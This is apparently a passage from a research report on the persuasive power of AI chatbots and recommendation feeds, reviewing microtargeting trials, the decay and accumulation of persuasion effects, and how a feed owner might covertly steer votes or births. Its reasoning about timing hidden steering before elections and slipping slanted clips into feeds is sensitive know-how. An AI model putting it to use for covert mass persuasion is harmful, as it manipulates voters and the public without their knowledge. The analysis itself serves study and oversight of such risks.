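Political microtargeting uses personal data to choose a message for each voter. Ben Tappin and four colleagues designed a trial of it that avoids both problems, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The trial covered two policies, a bill on US citizenship and a universal basic income. In 2022 the researchers showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements about one of these policies. They used the results to train a model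 to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. Then they recruited over 5,000 new people and showed them a random advertisement, the one with the best average result, or the one the model picked for them. The researchers controlled who saw what, so no platform could interfere.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, could be as much as 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding a second, third or fourth characteristic brought no further gain. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, in which a campaign could promote different issues to different people. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes the researchers' finding that targeting in that experiment was no more effective than showing everyone a single pretested advertisement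 on the same issue.

Tailoring advertisements to more than one fact about each person therefore added little. This may reflect the limits of the data as much as how people respond. Each added characteristic splits the sample into smaller groups, which makes estimates of the best advertisement for each group less reliable. A platform with a billion users could divide them much further before the groups became too small, but it lacks reliable feedback on opinions and votes, a problem that David Rand, one of the researchers, also raised with MIT News.

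The choice of comparison also matters here. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) simulated a targeted campaign during the 2020 presidential election, using five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. It showed the control group one of the five at random and used their reactions to train a model that predicted opinions of Biden after each advertisement. A model could beat random choice just by avoiding the ineffective advertisements, which a campaign can do for everyone without knowing anything about them.

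Simple testing might be the larger opportunity. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff mistake what moves them for what moves voters unlike them, and so don't take advantage of much of the variation between advertisements. The trial by Coppock and colleagues pointed the same way.

### Tailored messages written by AI

A campaign that makes its advertisements in advance can only choose among the ones it has, but a language model can write a new one for each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive. They gave GPT-4 political and demographic facts about some readers and not others. The tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a gap that could be due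 to chance. Changing the type and number of facts made no difference.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring and conversation in one design. They ran two surveys in May 2024, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position in one of four ways:

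- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the person had told the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out the person's own reasons to change

The researchers predicted that each method would work better than the one before. Most of them moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest. People also became more willing to vote for an imaginary candidate who held the view the AI had argued for, by a similar amount whatever the method. The surveys were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not one of 0.43 points.

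This result on conversation seems to contradict the *Science* experiments, in which chatting was about 3 points more persuasive than a written message. The amount of material might explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues checked that the arguments were much the same in every condition, and their conversations took at most a few minutes. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, controlled the material more strictly by giving the same arguments about immigration to a chatbot, to human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus, and to people who read them as a list. All three methods reduced polarization, measured as the distance of people's opinions from the middle position, by roughly 10 percentage points. With under 300 people in the chatbot and reading groups, the study could have missed a modest difference. But if conversation persuades mainly because it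 has room for more arguments, its advantage should disappear when the arguments are fixed, as it did in both studies.

Other trials are more favourable to tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of how AI can adapt to a person's bodily signals, reviews this research and cites a trial in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Because the trial compared GPT-4 with people, who were ordinary online workers rather than champion debaters, the result does not by itself show that the information helped. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a pair of studies on appeals for charity, tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. An owner who sometimes guesses wrong about users would therefore lose part of the gain, and a trial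 that compares tailored messages with mismatched ones will exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

Several of the best-known positive results measure how persuasive people find a message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, people judged political advertisements that suited their personality to be more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that a warning did not remove this preference. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers to suit the personalities of 297 people. People can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language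 and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they donated.

An average could also hide a large effect on a few people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this argument about the large social media trials, and cites a field experiment in which an online campaign had no average effect on voters but mobilized particular groups. The criticism is fair, and a feed could exploit such groups if they exist. However, anyone who examines enough groups will find one that seems to respond, and the model in the *Science* experiments could learn what worked on whom from tens of thousands of conversations but found very little.

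### Holding attention is a different job

There is much better evidence that a service can choose what will keep a person watching than that it can choose what will change that person's mind. In Kalra's Indian trial, replacing personalized posts with random ones cut time on the platform by 35% but did not measurably change political attitudes.

Walter's trial found the same gap between enjoyment and persuasion within a single conversation. People enjoyed talking to the AI more than reading the text or talking to a human, and felt that it had dealt better with their own concerns. Neither feeling predicted how much their opinions changed once Walter controlled for how much they had learned and how much they trusted the source. This part of his analysis is a correlation, but it fits with the trial's finding that the AI was more enjoyable than the alternatives but only about as persuasive.

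Attention can still increase persuasion indirectly, because people who stay longer see more messages. If the Indian result held for another service, going from random to personalized content would increase viewing time there by about 54% (1 / 0.65 = 1.54). If persuasion rose in proportion, the gain would be about ten times the 5% that personal data added to a chatbot's arguments. The true figure is probably lower, because each extra hour adds less than the one before, as in the Fox News model. Still, the gap is wide enough that an owner who had to choose would do better to personalize the entertainment than the message. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those who do.

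The two kinds of personalization can also work against each other. A system that maximizes viewing learns to show people what they already like, which in politics is often what they already believe. But people who disagree have the most room to change their minds. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 among those whose agreement was fairly high. An ordinary feed would tend to keep the message away from the first group, so a steered feed would have to send it to them anyway, inside something else they wanted to watch.

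Tailoring might matter more in a feed of short videos than in a long chat. A 30-second clip has room for one argument, so choosing the right one is important. This could be why tailoring to one characteristic helped so much with Tappin's advertisements and so little with chatbots. But a user sees hundreds of clips over a month, so the feed can eventually show them every argument, as the chatbot does in 14 minutes.

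Nobody has tested tailoring based on a long viewing history. The trials used a questionnaire, a handful of demographic facts or a single Facebook "like", and Matz and colleagues thought that using a full record would have produced larger effects. Argyle and colleagues also allow that tailoring to some hard-to-obtain fact might work where tailoring to party and age does not. A recommender with three years of someone's viewing history may well have such facts. However, the chatbots in the *Science* experiments had the most relevant information, the reader's current opinion and the reasons for it, and this increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point.

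### From paid text chats to stories and video

People in these trials were paid to take part, whereas a feed has to hold their attention for 14 minutes, a difficulty that a later section covers. The trials' use of text is less of a problem. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which a narrator speaking at 150 words a minute would get through in 13 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. An argument that persuades people in text should therefore work about as well, or slightly better, as a video. They add that a speaker's standing and rapport might matter more face to face.

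The chatbot results probably carry over fairly well to explainer videos and political podcasts, which can be as dense with claims. They are harder to apply to stories, because a soap opera contains hardly any checkable claims. The Brazilian novelas still affected births, which suggests that information is not the only way to persuade people.

The chatbot trials include some evidence on stories, and it is unfavourable. Storytelling was one of the eight strategies tested in the *Science* experiments, and it worked less well than supplying facts. In the 2026 contest, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such strategies may suit humans better than AI, since people may see a machine as less capable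 of empathy. But a story a chatbot tells to win an argument about tax is a poor proxy for a drama that people follow every evening for months.

The outcomes also differ, since the chatbots changed how far people agreed with a policy, whereas *MTV Shuga* and the Burkina Faso radio campaign changed private behaviour by correcting false beliefs or giving people new information. An AI could do the same quickly and cheaply, but none of the chatbot trials measured anything like a birth or an assault, and the costliest act in the 2026 experiments was giving away part of a pound. AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This matches the results for primaries and ballot measures, where voters have less information, and suggests a much smaller effect on a choice between two familiar parties.

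An entertainment service could also put a chatbot in the feed instead of turning its arguments into video. Users of X already call on Grok during political arguments. If a service included characters who talked with viewers about the programme and then about the news, the results from text chatbots would apply almost directly, for as long as viewers kept talking.

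## How long the effects last

Nearly every trial of AI persuasion measures opinions minutes after the conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, found that few teams contacted participants again weeks later. A 10-point shift in opinion that disappears within a week cannot affect an election a month away, so a forecast needs an estimate of persistence, the share of an initial effect that remains after a given time.

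### Campaign advertisements

In January 2006, the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers choose at random when his television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day for the study, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing improved by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran. In the following week the effect was −0.17 points.

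The heaviest advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter it swayed, but the gain in support had disappeared before the primary in March. Gerber and colleagues think the advertisements brought certain considerations to mind for a few days without changing viewers' settled judgement of the governor.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how quickly campaign advertisements lose their effect. They matched the number of advertisements shown in each media market to interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign, and with about 3,000 people for the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. In the presidential race, an advertisement's effect halved in about four days, and 5 to 10% of it remained after six weeks. In the other races, the effect halved in one to two days, and they found almost none left after five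 days.

Candidates chose where to advertise in these elections, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from a randomized trial. But the presidential advertisements had no effect on people who never watched television news, which suggests that the estimates reflect advertising and not other campaign activity in the same places.

### Going back to people who talked with AI

The longest follow-up of an AI trial comes from the contest between AI systems and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants to rate the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In their earlier *Science* experiments, they waited one month.

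Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a pilot in which a chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. They then surveyed participants repeatedly for nine weeks. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes a trial of conversations that favoured one election candidate.

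| Study | Message | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot defending social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 s.d. | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | About 9 points | 36–42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | AI favouring a candidate | 1 month | 2–3 points | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot on college fees | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 57% |
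| Chen and colleagues | Video on college fees | 5 weeks | 0.35 on a five-point scale | 56% |
| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot defending social media | 9 weeks | 0.17 s.d. | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI on British policies | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Human persuaders on British policies | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 5% |

After a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, and what remained could be due to chance. The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to answer it as people who had talked with a human. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

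The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on that second decision.

In other trials, how long the effects lasted varied widely. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a brief chat with an AI made people feel much warmer towards the other party, but most of the effect had gone within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 participants, found that an AI conversation raised people's scores for intellectual humility, and the gain had not shrunk after 14 days. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*,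 found that opinion articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month.

How carefully people think about a message may explain part of this range. Hill and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people who think a message through as they receive it update a stored judgement, which can outlast their memory of the message. The theory holds that people who pay less attention form an opinion when asked, from whatever they remember. In an experiment on urban growth that Hill and colleagues cite, the effect of strong arguments had mostly worn off after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

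Under this theory, the effects of a short clip between two football videos should last about as long as those of a campaign advertisement. The effects of a drama that people care about could last longer. Eight months later, viewers of *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria were still more likely to have had an HIV test.

### Fast loss, then a slow tail

The follow-ups do not fit the simplest model of forgetting, in which the same share of whatever remains disappears every month. About 39% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations survived the first month. At that rate, less than 0.01% would have been left after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found 14%. A constant rate could leave 14% only if 82% had survived the first month. These figures come from different experiments with different AI models, but that could hardly account for so large a gap.

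The 2000 election data have the same shape. An effect that kept halving every four days would fall below 0.1% of its original size in six weeks, yet 5 to 10% remained. When Hill and colleagues fitted a constant rate of decay, they got a half-life of 11 days, which understates the early loss. Curves that drop steeply and then flatten fitted slightly better. One of them gave a half-life of two days, so the four-day figure is approximate.

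A mixture of fast-fading and slow-fading opinion change would produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four-fifths of an effect halves every 2 days and the rest halves every 100 days. After 10 days 21% of the effect is left, nearly all of it the slow-fading kind, and after 100 days 10% is left.

### What repeated exposure adds up to

A feed can repeat a message for as long as people keep using it. Suppose that each exposure adds e to the effect, and that a share r of whatever has built up survives until the next exposure. After n exposures the total is

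e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Since r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches

e/(1 − r)

As an invented example, if each exposure shifts a population's behaviour by 0.1 percentage points (pp) and 90% of the effect survives until the next exposure, the total shift approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 pp. It reaches 0.65 pp after 10 exposures and 0.9 pp after 22. After that, new exposures mostly offset the fading of earlier ones.

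The limit depends heavily on r, the share of a message's effect that survives until the next message. With the same 0.1 pp per exposure, the limit is 0.2 pp if r is 0.5 and 10 pp if r is 0.99. Longer gaps between messages lower r. If effects halve every four days, daily messages build up to about 6 times the effect of one message, and weekly messages to only 1.4 times.

The slow-fading part of an effect adds more to the total than its size suggests. Suppose each daily message adds 0.1 pp, and, as before, four-fifths of that effect halves every 2 days and one-fifth halves every 100 days. The fast part levels off at about 0.27 pp and the slow part at about 2.9 pp, although the slow part takes 100 days to get halfway there. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of the slow part.

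The pattern is similar in the presidential data. Hill and colleagues simulated a race in which each household saw one candidate's advertisements twice a day for six weeks and the rival's once a day. The extra advertising gained that candidate 2.9 points on election day. About half of the gain came from the last week's advertisements and half from the remaining effect of the previous five weeks'.

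The formula overestimates the total because it ignores how many people remain to be convinced. At 2 pp per exposure and r = 0.99, it gives 200 pp, which is impossible. If half the population is open to the message and each exposure converts 4% of those it has not yet convinced, the first exposure still adds 2 pp, but the total levels off at about 40 pp. For small effects the correction is minor, reducing the 1 pp in the first example to 0.98 pp.

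Other limits apply even to small effects. As people hear an argument again, e should fall because the argument is no longer new to them. Rivals can also answer a campaign that they have had months to notice. These are forms of saturation, the point at which more exposure adds little.

Few studies have tested whether these effects build up over time. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people to spend eight weeks using either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income when the conversation allowed. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, and the effect did not grow over the weekly surveys. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for such arguments received 2.4 times as many as the third with the fewest, but their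 opinions moved no further.

That suggests an effect is hard to build up, but it is a weak test of the formula. The average participant had 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and more than half had none. With gaps that long between conversations, the formula also predicts little accumulation.

The trial gives a hint that the effect fades quickly. It was 0.10 s.d. among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, 0.06 among those with one in the previous week, and 0.034 overall. People chose their own topics, so these groups may differ in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

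Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could support a better test, in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly persuasive sessions with an AI. Outside the laboratory, the growing effect of Fox News on votes is the best sign that the effects of exposure build up over years, though the channel's audience and slant changed over the same period.

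### Effects fixed by a decision or a habit

The effects of an action can remain after the opinion behind it fades. Hill and colleagues examined this using county results from the 2000 US presidential election. Each viewing of an advertisement the day before the vote had about 28 times the effect of a viewing in the previous six weeks. In the last week, households in battleground markets saw about 25 advertisements a day for George W. Bush and 20 for Al Gore. The researchers estimate that this advantage gained Bush 0.64 points. Most of that gain would have worn off within a fortnight, but people had already voted by then.

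A feed owner who wanted to change an election result would therefore need an effect that lasts only a few days, and would do best to save most of the steering for the final week. Steering early can be a waste. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, while her opponent spent $25 million. She led until mid-September but lost badly.

Changes in births add up over time, unlike changes in opinion. If a feed lowered the yearly chance of a birth from 10% to 9.5% among a million women for ten years, there would be 5,000 fewer births a year and 50,000 fewer in all. That shortfall would remain even if the influence then stopped and the rate returned to 10% at once. Some women may have only postponed a child, however, and could have one later, which would reduce the shortfall. Postponement is less of a concern for Globo's viewers, who seem to have stopped having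 children sooner, than for the teenagers in the iPhone study.

A single decision can prolong an effect. A woman who chooses a contraceptive implant after hearing a radio campaign is protected for several years, even if she never hears another broadcast. A killing is permanent. Much of the reduction in assaults on nights when violent films drew large audiences also appears to have been permanent, since assaults did not rebound in the following weeks.

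Habits last because they keep exposing people to the influence. The conservative accounts that people followed after moving to X's ranked feed count in the formula as a new dose at every visit, without further effort by the platform. Organisations can also prolong the influence, as when a Ku Klux Klan chapter went on recruiting after *The Birth of a Nation* had left town. In the donation experiment, by contrast, the charity kept the money but the participants did not acquire a habit of giving.

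The most durable effect on votes, the gain that Berlusconi's party drew from early access to his television channels, may have begun partly in childhood. If the channels displaced reading, they could have affected how the youngest viewers later voted, even if those viewers remembered nothing they had watched. A trial that followed those children for a year or two could not have detected the effect, because they were still too young to vote.

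## How much attention such systems hold and what limits their control

The chatbot trials paid people to take part, but an entertainment service can reach people without paying them because they already spend hours a day with it.

### Hours a day, and who fills them

The average adult in Britain and the United States spends about 11 hours a day with media, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), which summarises a study by Ampere Analysis. That total counts overlapping activities separately, such as scrolling during a film. Streaming services take 1 hour 57 minutes, social media 1 hour 46 and YouTube 1 hour 35. People aged 16 to 29 spend 1 hour 54 minutes on social media and 1 hour 20 on music services. Some of this time involves little attention, since a third of YouTube users say they use it when they want something on in the background.

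Companies seldom publish how much of this time their algorithms fill, and the best-known figures are old. Netflix engineers wrote in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, and a YouTube executive said in 2018 that they drove more than 70% of viewing there. If those shares still held, and applied to streaming in general, recommendations would account for about 2 hours 40 minutes a day on streaming and YouTube alone. But "influenced" is a loose term, since Netflix users still pick a film from the rows on the screen. Users of a short-video feed have much less choice, because the algorithm always picks the next clip.

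A few companies own most of the big feeds. Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Alphabet has YouTube, and ByteDance built TikTok. All three increased their dominance of British online audiences (Brooker, 2026, *Biggest UK website owners*). Television is more divided. When British viewers look for something to watch, 26% try Netflix first, 25% the BBC and 15% ITV (Roseveare, 2026, *Ofcom*). But the share of people who watch a traditional broadcaster for at least 15 minutes a week fell from 78% in 2022 to 70% in 2025.

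Better ranking still adds viewing time. According to *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026), time per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, and ranking changes raised time on Reels, its short videos, by over 4%. Part of the gain came from a model that ranks a sequence of clips together instead of scoring each one separately. A platform's owner could use the same method to place a slanted clip where it would reduce viewing time the least.

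TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta's largest update to Reels ranking raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%. This figure doesn't measure viewing time, and Reels can grow by taking time from the rest of the app. Still, such a small gain suggests that better ranking no longer does much to make people open Instagram more often.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

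AI has made songs and videos almost free to produce, but people have no more time for them than before. The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks get 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

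Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the figure shows how much listening they get when no algorithm promotes them, and is not evidence that listeners reject AI music. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, 97% of people could not tell which was which. Other services may let more of these songs through. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from rival services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

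AI-made videos can reach huge audiences where the ranking lets them compete. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated story, viewed 186.5 million times, about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer cat. It cites a Facebook executive's statement that the platform treats such videos like any others, so users who like one get more. One hit is weak evidence about the typical AI video, but together with Deezer's figures it suggests that an owner's power comes mostly from the ranking. Generation makes it cheaper to supply the ranking system with clips that carry a chosen message.

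### AI-only video feeds and AI companions

Services that offer only AI-made video have struggled. OpenAI's Sora app, released in September 2025, reached the top of Apple's App Store. Downloads then fell while the app used enormous amounts of computing power, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* (in Chinese). The app has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), though The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company may bring it back. Meta launched a similar feed called Vibes, and Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, questioned whether the TikTok model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot.

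Conversation with AI characters has been more popular. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 73% had used an AI companion and just over half used one at least a few times a month. The most common reason they gave was that it was entertaining. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in ten children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that some in both groups use them for companionship.

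Popularity has not guaranteed a stable business. Character.AI, a leading companion service, had an estimated 20 to 28 million monthly users in August 2025. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had declared bankruptcy after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform and that the service would keep running. The new owner would take over millions of relationships between users and characters.

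### Receiving a message before accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then decides whether to accept it. A weak message that reaches most people can therefore shift a population more than a strong one that reaches few.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot changes the behaviour of 10% of the people who talk with it, but only 1% of the population talks with it. It would change the behaviour of 0.1% of the population. A series of clips that reaches 80% of the population and changes the behaviour of only 0.5% of its viewers would change the behaviour of 0.4%.

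Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with a teacher's video in the previous section, applied this framework to election campaigns. They first ran a second experiment with 5,267 people, using real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were college fees for undocumented immigrants, toilets for transgender people and the minimum wage. The minimum wage messages took the conservative side. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people, but the advertisements were 0.06 points ahead on a five-point scale of agreement.

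They then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, with and without a $1 reward, and also priced conversations on Prolific, a paid-survey website. In their first experiment, both the video and the chatbot had raised support for lower college fees by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. They assumed that the chatbot's effect would be just as large in the real world, but that an advertisement's would be only 1% as large, or 0.05 points.

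| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded person | People persuaded at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 |

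The advertisements cost more per persuaded person, but Chen and colleagues concluded that they were much easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 (73 of 8,253) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. To persuade 57,000 people this way, a campaign would have to show the advertisement to half of all American adults.

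The chatbot's cost advantage depends almost entirely on the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded person, and a month's campaign would persuade about 294,000 people. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost per persuaded person would rise to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy on college fees five weeks later, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

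The owner of an entertainment service avoids most of this cost because it already has an audience, whereas an outside campaign would have to buy the time. Suppose a person spends 1 hour 46 minutes a day on social media, half of it on one company's services, and the company uses 4% of that half for its message, the same share of airtime as the radio campaign in Burkina Faso. That person would receive about 13 hours of the message a year, compared with 16 hours of drama in the Rwandan reconciliation trial.

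### Exit and competition

Users who dislike a change in one feed can switch to another app. People in Britain and the United States use an average of 11.5 media platforms a week, including 4.1 streaming services, and Kalra's users switched when their feeds became random. But random feeds were duller, and an owner who kept the clips entertaining might lose few people. As with Fox News, more influence can be worth losing some of the audience. Leaving a social network also means losing contact with friends and favourite creators, a stronger tie than viewers have to a television channel.

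Rivals and opponents can answer a slanted message. British adults see about 12 news sources a month, and those aged 25 to 34 see 18, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey, explains that the questions now cover news people come across by chance, which raised the reported figures. People may also reach many of the 12 sources through the same few feeds and search engines, whose owners can decide which sources a user sees.

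Opposition is strongest in elections, where each side has money and a reason to reply to the other. Nobody campaigns against large families on a comparable scale, so a feed that favoured stories about such families might meet little organised resistance.

### When people know about the persuasion

People dislike being persuaded by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk with them. The descriptions varied at random in whether the conversation would be with a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

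People found the contact less acceptable when it came from a chatbot and when it was meant to persuade. Using a chatbot lowered acceptability by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, or about 0.4 standard deviations. People also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. However, using a chatbot did not increase their dislike of persuasion, and in Britain the two together lowered acceptability by less than the sum of their separate effects.

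But people were just as willing to talk with the chatbot as with a human. The participants only read a description, so what they would do in practice is uncertain, but the result suggests that disapproval would damage a campaign's reputation before it reduced its audience. Participants were also told who was contacting them and why, whereas the owner of a steered feed would probably not disclose its aim. Public disapproval therefore limits an owner mainly if people discover the steering.

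Outsiders can detect a tilted feed, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. Suppose an owner raised the share of videos about large families from 2.0% to 2.4%. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 21,000 videos from the steered feed and as many from an ordinary one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more if each user's videos resembled one another. A few hundred volunteers could supply the videos.

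The ordinary feed is harder to get, because only the company can run its service with the steering term λ set to zero. An auditor has to compare the current feed with last year's or a rival's, and either could differ for reasons other than steering. Even a clear tilt does not prove intent, since ranking for engagement alone can favour one side. Phone apps are also difficult to record. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some platform data, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access.

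### Where the limits are weak

Competition protects users less when rival apps belong to the same company, as Facebook and Instagram do. It protects them least when one government controls what all the companies may show. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation services to promote "mainstream" values and "positive energy". They apply to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, and to its domestic competitors, so a user who switches apps stays under the same rules. Because the rules are public, detecting this steering would not stop it.

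State influence has also reached an app with users abroad. In 2019 The Guardian published leaked TikTok moderation guidelines that told staff to restrict videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. TikTok said it had already withdrawn them. The United States passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could secretly manipulate the feed, though a sale would pass the ability to steer the feed to the new owner.

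A state or campaign can also exploit a feed it does not control. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who had come first. The files did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed or who had paid for all of it.

These cases document control over what people see, which is easier to prove than a change in what they do. China's government has encouraged larger families since 2021 and controls every major feed in the country, which gives it more power over feeds than any Western owner has. This was not enough to reverse the decline in births, and about a quarter fewer babies were born there in 2025 than in 2021. Births might have fallen further without the encouragement, and nobody outside the companies knows how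 strongly the feeds promoted it.

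## Estimates of the possible shift in births, violence and votes

No published study estimates how far an AI-curated entertainment system could shift births, violence or votes in a whole country. The totals below are rough new estimates, calculated from published measurements in two ways. The first applies the change that followed the arrival of a whole channel or device, which suggests what a system might cause just by existing. The second estimates the effect of a steered feed from its parts, which is closer to what an owner could cause on purpose.

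### What earlier media did by arriving

| Outcome | What arrived | Change across the population |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Globo, Brazil | 5% fewer |
| Births | iPhone, United States | 3–5% fewer |
| Violence | Violent films, United States | About 5% fewer evening assaults on the biggest weekends |
| Violence | RTLM, Rwanda | 11% more perpetrators |
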